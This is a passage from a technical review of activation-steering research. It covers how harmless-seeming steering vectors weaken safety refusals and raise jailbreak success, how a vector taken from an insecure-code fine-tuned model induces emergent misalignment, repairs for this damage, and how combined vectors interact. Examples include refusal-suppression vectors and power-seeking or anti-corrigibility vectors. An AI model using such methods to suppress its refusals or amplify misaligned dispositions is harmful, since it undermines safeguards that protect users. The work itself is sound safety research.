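| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, quietly changing an opinion while rewording it |
| Normative judgement | Moral dilemmas, political views |

They steered only to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or increase harmful answers. In the harmfulness runs they weakened refusals on purpose, so only the hallucination and bias runs are evidence about harmless vectors.

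Side effects were largest for social behaviours and normative judgement, regardless of the steering target. Reasoning hardly changed. Steering against hallucination sometimes shifted political views, to the left on Gemma and to the right on Llama. On Llama, one version of this steering also partly broke refusals and made answers more biased and less moral. Steering to reduce bias changed hallucination rates on Gemma and Qwen, and on Qwen it could reduce stereotyping while increasing agreement with toxic statements.

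Siu and colleagues summarise side effects in a score called entanglement. They square the change on each dataset outside the steered perspective, average the squares and take the square root. A change of 10 points on one dataset and none on three others gives a score of 5, as does a change of 5 points on all four. Improvements count as much as losses, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model became less safe.

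The paper also divides the improvement on the target behaviour by entanglement. For hallucination, only two of the 15 combinations of method and model had a ratio above 1, compared with 13 of 15 for bias. Four of the hallucination ratios were negative, all on Gemma. Entanglement can't be below zero, so a negative ratio must mean that steering made the target behaviour worse. The paper instead interprets it as more side effects than benefit.

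### Vectors from a badly fine-tuned model

A vector can also carry over misbehaviour from training. In emergent misalignment, a model that a developer fine-tunes on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector could reproduce this. (They are not the group behind BiPO.)

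They fine-tuned chat models on insecure code and ran each original and its fine-tuned copy on the same programming requests. The vector is the copy's average activation minus the original's. They added this vector to the original model and counted coherent harmful answers to requests on other subjects. The table shows the percentages of such answers for four of their six models on one of two test sets.

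| Model | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning. But they amplified the vector well beyond the average shift that fine-tuning had produced. Without amplification, the vector led Qwen 3.5 27B to give harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. This comparison is also imperfect, because fine-tuning can affect every layer and the vector is added at only a few. Still, amplification could explain why the vector does more damage than the fine-tuning it came from.

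The test also measures something narrower than emergent misalignment in its usual sense. A model with emergent misalignment may give malicious answers to innocent questions while still refusing openly harmful requests. Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so the results mainly show that refusals weakened on subjects unrelated to code.

The rise in harmful answers depended on the content of the fine-tuning data, since vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable rise. The insecure code was harmful by design, so the risk lies in reusing vectors of unknown origin rather than in steering for a harmless aim.

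### Removing a learned component

Li and Kasneci argue that the part of a vector that weakens refusals is largely separate from the part that produces the intended behaviour. Instead of assuming that the harmful part lies along the known refusal direction r, they learn a direction b of length one and remove it:

v* = c(v − (b·v)b)

The factor c restores the vector's original length. Training starts from a random b and adjusts it to satisfy three aims:

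- On harmful prompts, the steered model should be at least as likely as the unsteered one to produce refusal words in its first four tokens.
- On prompts about the target behaviour, the changed vector should have nearly the same effect as the original.
- On harmless prompts that sound harmful, refusals should not increase.

The first aim is the loss to minimise, and the other two are constraints. The training objective is

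L(safety) + λ₁(L(effect) − ε₁) + λ₂(L(false refusal) − ε₂)

where each ε is the loss allowed for that constraint. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise when training exceeds the allowance and fall when there is room to spare, so nobody has to choose the balance by hand for each vector.

They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak). The table gives the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of behaviour and condition in brackets.

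| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing r. It also worked on three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci had not used in training. Across all tested strengths and conditions, the rate averaged over the three behaviours never rose more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate.

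The changed vectors had 105% of the original effect on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B, where positive steering fell to about 75%. Li and Kasneci suggest that the removed component had been counteracting the intended effect. Rescaling alone could explain some of the gain. If b has a cosine of 0.4 with v, removing b leaves v with 92% of its length, and restoring that length makes the rest of the vector 9% stronger.

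The fall below the unsteered rate on both Qwen models also complicates the claim that the damage is separable. Removing only the harmful part of a vector should return the rate to the unsteered level. A lower rate means that the changed vector promotes refusal, which the training loss rewards. Projection can make a vector promote refusal even though it only removes a component. Suppose v has length one, with a cosine of −0.1 with r and 0.4 with b, and b has a cosine of −0.5 with r. After b is projected out, and before rescaling, the overlap with r is −0.1 − (0.4 × −0.5) = +0.1, so the vector now pushes towards refusal instead of away from it.

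The constraints mostly kept this extra push from making the models refuse too much. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed. On harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered rate. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the target behaviour scored worse than without steering.

Each vector needs its own repair, because the learned directions for different behaviours on the same model only partly overlap, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three learned directions from a new sycophancy vector on Qwen 7B, the added risk fell from 10.6 points to 4.7, a repair of just over half the damage. Learning one direction took about 90 minutes on one A100 GPU for the two smaller models, far longer than building the steering vector itself.

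### Steering only some requests

Conditional steering applies an unchanged vector to only some requests. The version that Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses the model's activations to determine whether to steer the model on a given request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several related methods that increase refusals mainly for harmful requests. With a formatting or helpfulness vector, a developer would do the opposite and turn steering off when a request looks harmful.

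Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with two alternatives: their standard setting, which rejects vectors that change the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts, and a setting without that check. Removing the check often more than doubled entanglement. Conditional steering produced less entanglement than the setting without the check. For hallucination, it was usually more effective than either alternative, with only slightly more entanglement than the standard setting. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resemble the ordinary prompts used to set the trigger. It also did not prevent Llama's loss of refusals under hallucination steering, described above.

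The method depends on recognising harmful requests, which jailbreaks are designed to disguise. On a set of plain and jailbreak requests in *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024), a simple probe on the model's activations flagged 67%, and Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, flagged 70%. Some of the requests they missed were not clearly harmful. Suppose a helpfulness vector adds 20 percentage points to the attack success rate and a classifier switches it off for 70% of harmful requests. If the increase is spread evenly across those requests, 6 points remain. More would remain if the requests that fool the classifier also tend to fool the model.

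False alarms do less harm in this use. The probe also flagged 20% of ordinary conversation tasks, but the model would still answer those, just without the formatting vector.

### Training the model to tolerate a vector

Stickland and colleagues changed the model instead of the vector. Their problem was the reverse of the one above. A vector that adds refusals to Llama 2 7B Chat made it safer but much worse at ordinary conversation. Their method, KL-then-steer, trains a copy M′ of the model so that its answers with a vector match the original model M's answers without one. It minimises the average of

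KL(M′ with v ‖ M)

over many vectors v. Each training batch uses a vector for a randomly chosen concept, with a random strength and sign, and some batches use no vector at all. Nearly all the prompts are ordinary questions. That is why training doesn't simply cancel the vector everywhere, since the model has no practice at ignoring it on jailbreaks.

They compared this with DPO training on safety data, and merged the two sets of trained weights. MT-Bench has 80 conversation tasks, and GPT-4 scores the responses out of 10.

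| Model | Steering | Jailbreak success (%) | Success of a stronger attack (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | Strong | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | None | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | Strong | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |
| DPO | None | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| DPO | Weak | 13.4 | 80 | 6.17 |
| Both | None | 16.2 | 82 | 6.57 |
| Both | Weak | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |

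With strong steering, KL-then-steer recovers 0.5 of the 1.86 points lost on MT-Bench and gives the same protection. With moderate steering, it scores 6.43, compared with 6.05 for the original model steered the same way. Stickland and colleagues report that their best combination prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but their table shows the rate falling from 20.3% to 13.5%, a cut of about a third, most of which DPO achieves alone.

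In the DPO rows, stacking steering on preference training helped little. Weak steering lowered jailbreak success by 0.9 points, and stronger steering did no better, whereas the original model kept improving as steering increased. The steering vector came from the same paired answers that made up half of the DPO training data, and the researchers suggest that it repeated what DPO had already taught the model. The apparent rise from 78% to 80% under the stronger attack is a difference of one request out of 50.

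None of this tests whether KL-then-steer can restore refusals that a harmless vector has weakened. The training might also cancel the effect of a helpfulness vector, because it uses the ordinary questions where that effect is wanted. An anti-sycophancy vector still worked on the trained model, so the cancellation isn't complete. A version for harmless vectors would train the steered model to keep its original refusals on harmful prompts and would leave out ordinary prompts.

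### Is the damage inherent to steering?

Some ordinary steering vectors strengthen refusals, and a learned projection can repair others that weaken them. Developers can weaken refusals without being careless, because the usual method for making a vector includes nothing to protect them. The obvious correction, removing the refusal direction, leaves most of the damage in place. According to Cao and colleagues, a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusals.

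Safety training may be partly at fault. If a refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, many changes unrelated to safety could disturb it. A good test would be to train the model to refuse while random vectors are active, then check whether it still refuses when steered with unrepaired vectors.

Until then, Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests on the steered model whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The tests need to include jailbreaks, because a damaged model may still refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. They also need to include harmless requests that sound harmful, because otherwise a repair that makes the model refuse everything would get a perfect score.

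## What happens when several steering vectors are added at once?

In most experiments that added two or three steering vectors at once, the model changed in all the intended ways to some degree, but merging five vectors into one mostly failed. When the vectors all serve the same goal, their average can work better than a single vector. The evidence comes from open-weight chat models, mostly of 4 to 8 billion parameters, though one group tested models of up to 70 billion. In all the experiments below, the researchers added the vectors without correcting them for each other.

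### Five behaviours merged at one layer

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) report the least successful attempt in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: myopia (short-sightedness about rewards), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They built a CAA vector for each behaviour from 500 two-option questions, then measured how often the model picked the option that shows the behaviour on new questions.

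They first tested each vector alone at layer 15. Four of the five shifted their target behaviour in both directions, by varying amounts. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect, so its failure in the later experiments is not evidence for or against stacking.

They then merged all five vectors at layer 15 in eight ways. They summed or averaged the vectors, with or without first weighting each one by its best solo coefficient, and then added or subtracted the result. Only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction, and not consistently. Myopia rose more when they added the weighted sum than it had with the myopia vector alone, but it also rose when they subtracted the weighted sum. Opposition to immigration generally moved the wrong way, falling when they added the merged vector and rising when they subtracted it. None of the merged vectors had much effect on wealth seeking, and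 some made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

The coefficients explain part of this failure. These are the values that worked best for each vector alone at layer 15:

| | Myopia | Wealth seeking | Agreeableness | Anti-immigration | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtracting | −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −5 |

An unweighted average of five vectors gives each a coefficient of 0.2. This is a tenth of the value that worked best for the myopia vector when used alone, so one would expect a weak effect on myopia even if the vectors didn't interfere. An unweighted sum gives each vector a coefficient of 1, which is half the best value for myopia and twice the best value for agreeableness.

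The weighted sum has a different problem. If the five vectors have equal lengths and are perpendicular to each other, the squared length of the subtracted sum is 1 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 + 25 = 31.25, and the sycophancy vector accounts for 25 of that, or 80%. The merged vector would then consist mostly of a vector that doesn't steer sycophancy but still disturbs the activations.

The real lengths probably weren't equal, because van der Weij and colleagues did not normalise their vectors. *ORBIT* (2026), which introduces a method for steering several traits at once, reports that the lengths of its trait vectors vary substantially between layers. Which trait has the longest vector also changes with depth, so one trait can dominate a plain sum.

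It isn't clear whether the reversals come from spillover or from interaction. For example, if the agreeableness vector alone made the model less opposed to immigration, adding it to the anti-immigration vector could reverse the result without any interaction. Distinguishing the two would require each vector's solo effect on the other four behaviours, but the solo results cover only the behaviour each vector targets.

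### The same behaviours at separate layers

Van der Weij and colleagues also tried injecting each vector at a different layer: myopia at layer 11, wealth seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and anti-immigration at 15. They scaled all five by a single coefficient, which they varied from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05.

The effects on myopia and wealth seeking were about as large as with each vector alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less reliable. The anti-immigration vector worked only at small coefficients, where agreeableness moved in the wrong direction. At larger coefficients, the scores drifted towards 0.5, the score of a model that always gives the same answer. Accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code, a measure of general ability, fell by only a couple of percentage points at coefficients of −1 and +1.

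Van der Weij and colleagues had expected the vectors to interfere with each other even when injected at separate layers. They conclude that this interference matters less than the change of direction caused by merging the vectors, and that injecting them at separate layers is the more promising method.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate layers. The researchers tried 81 coefficients with separate layers, but only four merged vectors in each direction. They never tested the plain sum at a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5, where it might have worked. The two methods are also similar, because layers 11 to 15 are adjacent and every later layer receives all five vectors either way. Separate layers may still help, because the model can process each vector before the next is added. Testing the plain sum at the same 81 coefficients would be a simple way to check whether the difference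 came from steering strength.

### Two merged vectors that both worked

Merging has worked with fewer vectors. Cao and colleagues, who developed BiPO, trained each vector separately, then summed pairs of them and added each sum at one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 rated the model's written answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Behaviour scored | Other vector in the pair | No steering | Own vector | Both vectors |
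|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | Power-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Accepting changes that make it less helpful, harmless and honest | Hallucination | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | Accepting such changes | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

Each of the four behaviours scores higher with both vectors than with its own vector alone, which Cao and colleagues call synergy. But for each behaviour, the table lacks one cell of the four-cell test, the other vector's effect when used alone. If the wealth-seeking vector alone raises the power-seeking score by 0.29, the two effects add and the interaction is zero. Such an effect is quite plausible, since an answer that shows a desire for money may also show a desire for influence.

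Adding vectors also makes the steering stronger. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.41 times as long as either, and it is longer still if they point partly in the same direction. Some of the gain might therefore come from added strength, which a larger coefficient on one vector would also have supplied. Cao and colleagues give one example comparing the wealth-seeking vector at a coefficient of 2 with both vectors at 1. The answer with both vectors discusses influence as well as money, while the other discusses only money. One example can't settle the question, but this is the right comparison to make across the whole test set.

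Subtracting the vectors has a much smaller combined effect than adding them. The power-seeking score falls to 1.20 with the power-seeking vector alone and to 1.18 with both vectors. The minimum score is 1, so the second vector had little room to lower the score further.

### Two instructions at once

Vectors for formatting and length seem to combine fairly easily. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) builds vectors for instructions such as "answer in lowercase letters only". Each vector is the mean activation on requests with the instruction minus the mean activation on the same requests without it.

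One study tested two combinations of steering vectors on the chat model Phi-3 Mini. One paired a format instruction with an instruction to be brief, and the other paired lowercase text with a ban on a particular word. The study added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. Both combinations improved the model's compliance with both instructions, as measured by programs that count sentences or look for the forbidden word.

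A vector's name can mislead even on a task as simple as banning a word. Adding a vector built from requests not to use a word made the word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues instead built a vector from requests to include the word and subtracted it.

Their way of setting the strength may have helped the vectors coexist. For formats and word bans, they set the activation's position along the steering direction, as Ogasawara and colleagues do, using the average position for requests that include the instruction as the target. The strength of a vector at a later layer therefore accounts for any change an earlier vector has already made along the later vector's direction, whereas two overlapping vectors with fixed strengths would both push along the direction they share. The brevity vector used a fixed coefficient, so this can explain only part of the result.

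Stolfo and colleagues added the vectors at separate layers because van der Weij and colleagues had reported that merging vectors failed. They didn't try merging themselves, so their success doesn't show that separate layers were necessary. They also expect trouble when instructions conflict, but neither of the instruction pairs they tested conflicted.

### A language and a manner of answering

In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B Instruct to answer in Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese and, at the same time, to answer either informally or unsafely. They left safe and formal answers out of the combined tests because the model already gives those by default, so steering towards them could hardly raise the scores.

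Their method spreads each intervention across the whole model. It adds a vector to the output of every attention head (one of the parallel parts of a layer that move information between tokens), with a separate vector for each step of the answer. They compared three simple ways to set the strength:

- Steer only the first token.
- Steer every token equally.
- Start strongly and reduce the strength steadily to zero.

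With one property, steering only the first token failed almost completely for languages. In one case, the model was supposed to name two types of desert in Italian and began with "Due", Italian for "two". Without further steering, it continued as if the word were English, with "to the arid climate". Steering every token equally kept the answer in Italian, but at a coefficient of 4 the text became nonsense. Steering with declining strength worked about as well and reduced fluency less.

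To steer two properties at once, Scalena and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for language and for informality, and 1.5 for unsafe answers. They report that steering achieved both properties with little loss of fluency. Putting worked examples in the prompt did worse, because the model adopted the language but mostly not the unsafe or informal manner. A method that adjusts the steering strength at every token gave the best balance in most cases.

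These results suggest that steering at a constant strength pushes harder than most answers need. After a few words of Italian, the text already written keeps the model writing in Italian, and further steering mainly risks damaging the answer. When two vectors are added, both cause this unnecessary disturbance. But Scalena and colleagues mainly compare methods of setting the strength, so their experiment gives stronger evidence that two properties can appear together than that neither weakens the other.

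### Larger models, with each vector at its best layer

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest and most recent test of plain addition. They used two Llama 3.1 chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 14 and 32 billion. They built vectors for nine languages, for conciseness and for refusal suppression, which makes a model comply with harmful requests.

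They first tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language vectors worked best at an early layer, while conciseness and refusal-suppression vectors worked best at a middle layer. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, they then used layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the other two. They scaled all vectors to length one before multiplying them by their strengths, so that none would dominate just because it was longer.

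For comparison, they asked the unsteered models for the same things in words, with instructions such as "Keep it short". The results differed between combinations:

| Combination | Steering compared with the prompt | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language and refusal suppression | Better on average on all four models | Largest and steadiest lead on Llama 70B, widest spread between languages on Llama 8B |
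| Language and conciseness | Generally worse | Wider spread between languages on all four models, weakest result on Llama 8B |
| All three | Better on all four models | More spread than with either pair |

The combination of all three vectors is partly a merged injection, because it adds refusal suppression and conciseness at the same layer. Its success is further evidence that two vectors can work when they share a layer.

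### Beating a prompt is not the same as keeping each effect

The comparison with prompts depends on how well the prompts work, and on harmful requests they work badly. A safety-trained model tends to decline when a prompt asks it not to refuse, and Kang and colleagues note that the prompted models refused frequently. Their overall score makes this weakness decisive, because it is the harmonic mean of the separate measures:

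score = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A harmonic mean is low if any of the scores it combines is low. If a prompt scores 0.95 for answering in the right language, 0.90 for relevance and 0.10 for complying with the harmful request, its overall score is 0.25. Steering that scores 0.70 on all three has an overall score of 0.70, even though it does worse than the prompt on language and relevance.

On harmless questions, nothing stops the model from following the prompt, and a request for a short answer in German is easy to follow. Steering did worse than prompting on this combination. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to a slight overlap between the language and conciseness vectors at late layers, but the difference in prompt quality could produce the same pattern even if the vectors combined equally well in both cases.

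Steering towards some languages would lower the conciseness score even if the conciseness vector worked perfectly. The score is one minus the ratio of the steered answer's length to a baseline answer's length, counted in tokens, and some languages need more tokens than English for the same content. If the baseline is an English answer of 200 tokens, an English answer with half the content would take 100 tokens and score 0.50. In a language that needs 1.5 times as many tokens, the same answer would take 150 tokens and score 0.25. For the combination of all three, the researchers took the baseline for every model from Llama 8B's steered answers, so a model that naturally writes less than Llama 8B would get some credit for conciseness that steering hadn't produced.

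An appendix to the paper tests more directly whether a vector keeps its effect when another is added. For each language, it compares the score for language steering alone with the scores for the combinations. On Qwen2.5 32B, adding refusal suppression lowered the score for German and Russian but not for the other seven languages.

That is encouraging, but the two scores measure different things. The first combines language and relevance on harmless questions, while the second adds compliance and uses harmful requests. Suppose language steering alone scores 0.80 on both language and relevance. With the second vector, language falls to 0.70, relevance stays at 0.80 and compliance is 0.95. The overall score would still be 0.80, hiding the drop in language. The overall score could also fall because of poor compliance, even if the language vector works as well as before. Testing the language vector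 with and without refusal suppression on the same prompts, and comparing only the share of answers in the right language, would avoid both problems.

### Vectors that share one goal

Steering vectors that share a purpose can also be combined. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) used nine vectors to reduce social bias, each targeting one kind, such as bias about age, race or religion. They averaged the nine and called the result a steering vector ensemble.

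They tested it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which a biased model tends to pick a stereotyped answer. For each kind of bias, they ran 50 trials to find the examples and the coefficient that gave the best single vector. The table shows accuracy in percent, calculated by averaging their published figures for the nine kinds of bias.

| Model | No steering | Vector for that kind of bias | Average of all nine vectors |
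|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.0 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.6 | 83.8 | 83.2 |

The ensemble beats the specialised vector in 19 of the 27 cases, including eight of nine on Mistral but only four of nine on Qwen. The gain is clear on Mistral, very small on Llama and absent on Qwen. Siddique and colleagues also compare the ensemble with the average result of single vectors across all the questions, and the ensemble does better on all three models. That comparison is easier to win because it mostly tests each single vector on kinds of bias it wasn't made for.

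Averaging helps here for the same reason that it helps to average repeated measurements. Write each vector as a shared part b, which reduces bias in general, plus a remainder nᵢ that comes from its particular topic and examples:

vᵢ = b + nᵢ

Suppose each steering vector is the sum of a shared vector b and a remainder. The average of k steering vectors is then b plus the average of their remainders. If the remainders all have length s and are perpendicular to each other and to b, their average has length s/√k, while b keeps its full length. For example, if b and the remainders all have length 1, a single steering vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with b. Averaging nine of them shrinks the remainder to a third of its length and raises the similarity to 0.95.

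The five vectors for Llama 2 had no such shared part to offset the effect of averaging, which reduces each of five perpendicular vectors to a fifth of its strength. Averaging can therefore strengthen vectors meant for the same goal but weaken vectors meant for different goals.

If this account is right, an ensemble should also do less damage than a single vector, because averaging removes the part of each vector that only disturbs the model. Mistral's results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fit this prediction. Single vectors lowered its accuracy from 50.3% to 42.8% on average, while the ensemble lowered it to 46.6%. Single vectors raised Llama's score from 52.9% to 56.0%, and the ensemble raised it to 58.1%. Qwen's scores hardly changed.

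It is less certain what the shared part represents. It could be a general aversion to stereotypes or a greater willingness to answer that one can't tell. That answer is right for half of the BBQ questions, where the text doesn't contain enough information, so a vector that made the model more willing to give it would raise accuracy on that half for every kind of bias. Averaging would preserve either tendency equally well. Separate scores for the two halves would help to distinguish the two tendencies, because a greater willingness to say that one can't tell would lower accuracy on the other half, where the text gives the answer.

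Siddique and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by pooling the examples for all nine kinds of bias and building one vector from the pool. On Mistral, that vector lowered accuracy on the full set of questions from 53.6% to 40.5%, while the ensemble raised it to 69.3%. The gap is surprising because, with the difference in means and equal numbers of examples, pooling the examples and averaging the vectors give the same result. But they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired examples are largest. That method doesn't guarantee the same result, and it doesn't determine which way along that direction the vector should point. A vector pointing the wrong way would explain an accuracy below the unsteered level, though the poorer choice of examples in the pool might explain it too.

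They also tested bias involving race and gender together, and race and social class together, neither of which they had used to build a vector. The ensemble beat the unsteered model in all six cases but didn't reliably beat single vectors. On Mistral's questions about race and gender, the ensemble scored 64.5%, while the nine single vectors averaged 67.0% and the vector for disability bias scored 71.7%.

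A later version of the paper weakens this evidence further. There, Siddique and colleagues report results only for single vectors on Mistral, and list combining vectors for different kinds of bias as future work. They give no reason for dropping the ensemble experiment, which best illustrates the argument from averaging, though the argument itself remains sound.

### Why the results differ

Studies of combined steering vectors attribute most of the results to the choice of layer, and probably overstate its effect. BiPO's pairs worked at a shared layer, as did two of the three vectors in the largest combination that Kang and colleagues tested. The evidence against merging comes mainly from the Llama 2 experiment, which covered one model and allowed many more attempts to find a good strength when the vectors were at separate layers.

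Vector strength is a more convincing explanation. Averaging weakened the five Llama 2 vectors, weighting gave an ineffective vector a large share of the sum, and the separate-layer test used the same coefficient for all five. Van der Weij and colleagues themselves expect better results with a different coefficient for each vector. Stolfo, Scalena and Kang, with their respective colleagues, all set the strength separately for each property. Cao and colleagues used a strength of 1 for every vector, but they had trained the vectors to work at that strength.

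The number of vectors may also matter. The experiments that mostly succeeded combined two or three vectors, while the one that mostly failed combined five. Kang and colleagues tested both pairs and sets of three on the same models, and steering still beat the prompt with three vectors, though results varied more between languages. None of these experiments compared five vectors with two or three on the same model, so we can't separate the effect of using more vectors from the effects of other differences between the experiments.

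The later experiments also used behaviours that are easier to combine. An answer can be in German, in lowercase and short all at once, and each property affects a different aspect of the text. Power-seeking and wealth-seeking go together naturally. Myopia, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, by contrast, are broader dispositions with no obvious connection, and their vectors may affect many of the same judgements.

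The two-option test makes that worse because it measures the vectors' combined effect with one number, the log-odds of one answer over the other. If the wealth-seeking vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the wealth-seeking option and the other four vectors each subtract 0.3, the total is −0.2, and steering seems to have failed. In a written answer, the model could still express an interest in money in one sentence and agree with the user in the next. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector likewise failed on two-option questions with the 13B model, although sycophancy vectors worked on written answers from other models. Some of the failures on Llama 2 might therefore look milder in written answers, which van der Weij and colleagues did not test.

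## Why do vectors interfere, and why does adding more stop helping?

Two steering vectors interfere most obviously when they overlap, because each also pushes along the other's direction. Perpendicular vectors can interfere too, because each added vector moves the activation further from the values the model normally computes, and the combined effect of several vectors on later layers isn't the sum of their separate effects. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models steered with one or two vectors. Two papers plot results against the number of vectors, and in both, results get worse once enough vectors are added.

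### The arithmetic of overlap

Take two steering vectors u and v, each of length one, with a cosine similarity of c. Adding a·u + b·v moves the activation

- along u by a + bc
- along v by b + ac

The terms bc and ac come from the overlap, and they vanish when the vectors are perpendicular.

Ogasawara and colleagues report a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for AI coordination and power-seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat. If a user wants more coordination and less power-seeking and sets the coefficients to a = 1 and b = −1, the activation moves by 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 along the coordination direction and by −0.13 along the power-seeking direction, so the two vectors mostly cancel. If the user wants more of both and sets both coefficients to 1, the activation moves by 1.87 along each direction, which may be past the point where steering works best.

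Milder overlaps also change how far the activation moves. *ORBIT* reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between vectors for casual and empathetic ones. With both coefficients at 1, the activation moves by 0.55 along each direction in the first pair and by 1.46 in the second, more than two and a half times as far.

A user can choose coefficients that correct for the overlap. To move the activation by 1 along u without moving it along v, solve a + bc = 1 and b + ac = 0:

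a = 1 / (1 − c²), b = −c / (1 − c²)

At c = 0.87, the coefficients are about 4.1 and −3.6. The combined shift has a length of about 2.0, twice the length needed with u alone if the overlap didn't matter. Such large coefficients also amplify any errors in the two vectors. The table gives the length of the shortest shift that produces each pair of movements.

| Movement along u and v | c = 0 | c = 0.46 | c = 0.87 |
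|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| +1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| +1 and −1 | 1.41 | 1.92 | 3.92 |

Overlap between vectors makes it easier to strengthen two related behaviours together and much harder to separate them. This may be one reason why BiPO's power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors combined so well. Ogasawara and colleagues report a cosine of 0.73 between their own vectors for those behaviours on the same model, although BiPO's vectors could overlap by a different amount.

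### Overlap causes spillover

This arithmetic produces spillover but no interaction. Adding u alone moves the activation by ac along v, so a single-vector run can detect the effect. A four-cell test of the activation's position along v would give an interaction of exactly zero.

An example from Ogasawara and colleagues comes close to this. A chatbot for psychotherapy should be warm without being sycophantic, so they subtracted a sycophancy vector and added a warmth vector. Their published scores fill all four cells:

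| Trait scored | Neither | Sycophancy subtracted | Warmth added | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 | +6.0 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 | −1.0 |

With both vectors, warmth falls to less than half its unsteered level, although the aim was to raise it. The interaction is only −1, so nearly all of the fall is spillover from the sycophancy vector, which lowers warmth by 35 points on its own. The warmth vector alone adds only 4.5 points, too few to offset this.

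Other results from the same paper do show interactions. The researchers varied the coefficient of one vector from −1 to +1 while holding a second vector fixed, and recorded how far the first trait's score moved. The score is the average difference between the model's raw scores for the two answer options. Without an interaction, the score should move by the same amount whether the second vector is at −1 or +1. The power-seeking score moved by 0.77 with the coordination vector at −1 and by 2.28 with it at +1.

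This could happen because a vector's effect flattens or reverses outside its steerable range, and an overlapping vector can push the activation out of that range, where the first vector has little effect. If both vectors are scaled alike, setting the coordination coefficient to −1 shifts the activation by −0.87 along the power-seeking direction. Varying the power-seeking coefficient from −1 to +1 then moves the activation from −1.87 to +0.13, and nearly half of that path lies outside the steerable range.

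### Every vector adds to the total shift

Perpendicular vectors avoid the overlap problem, but they still move the activation. The sum of k perpendicular vectors of strength a has length

a√k

Four vectors therefore move the activation twice as far as one, and nine move it three times as far. If the text degrades once the total shift exceeds some length B, each of the k vectors can have a strength of at most B/√k. With nine vectors, each can be at most a third as strong as a single vector used alone.

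If k steering vectors each have length a and every pair has the same positive cosine c, their sum has length a√(k + k(k − 1)c). Four vectors with a cosine of 0.5 therefore move the activation by 3.16a, compared with 2a if they were orthogonal, although the other vectors also add to the movement in each vector's direction.

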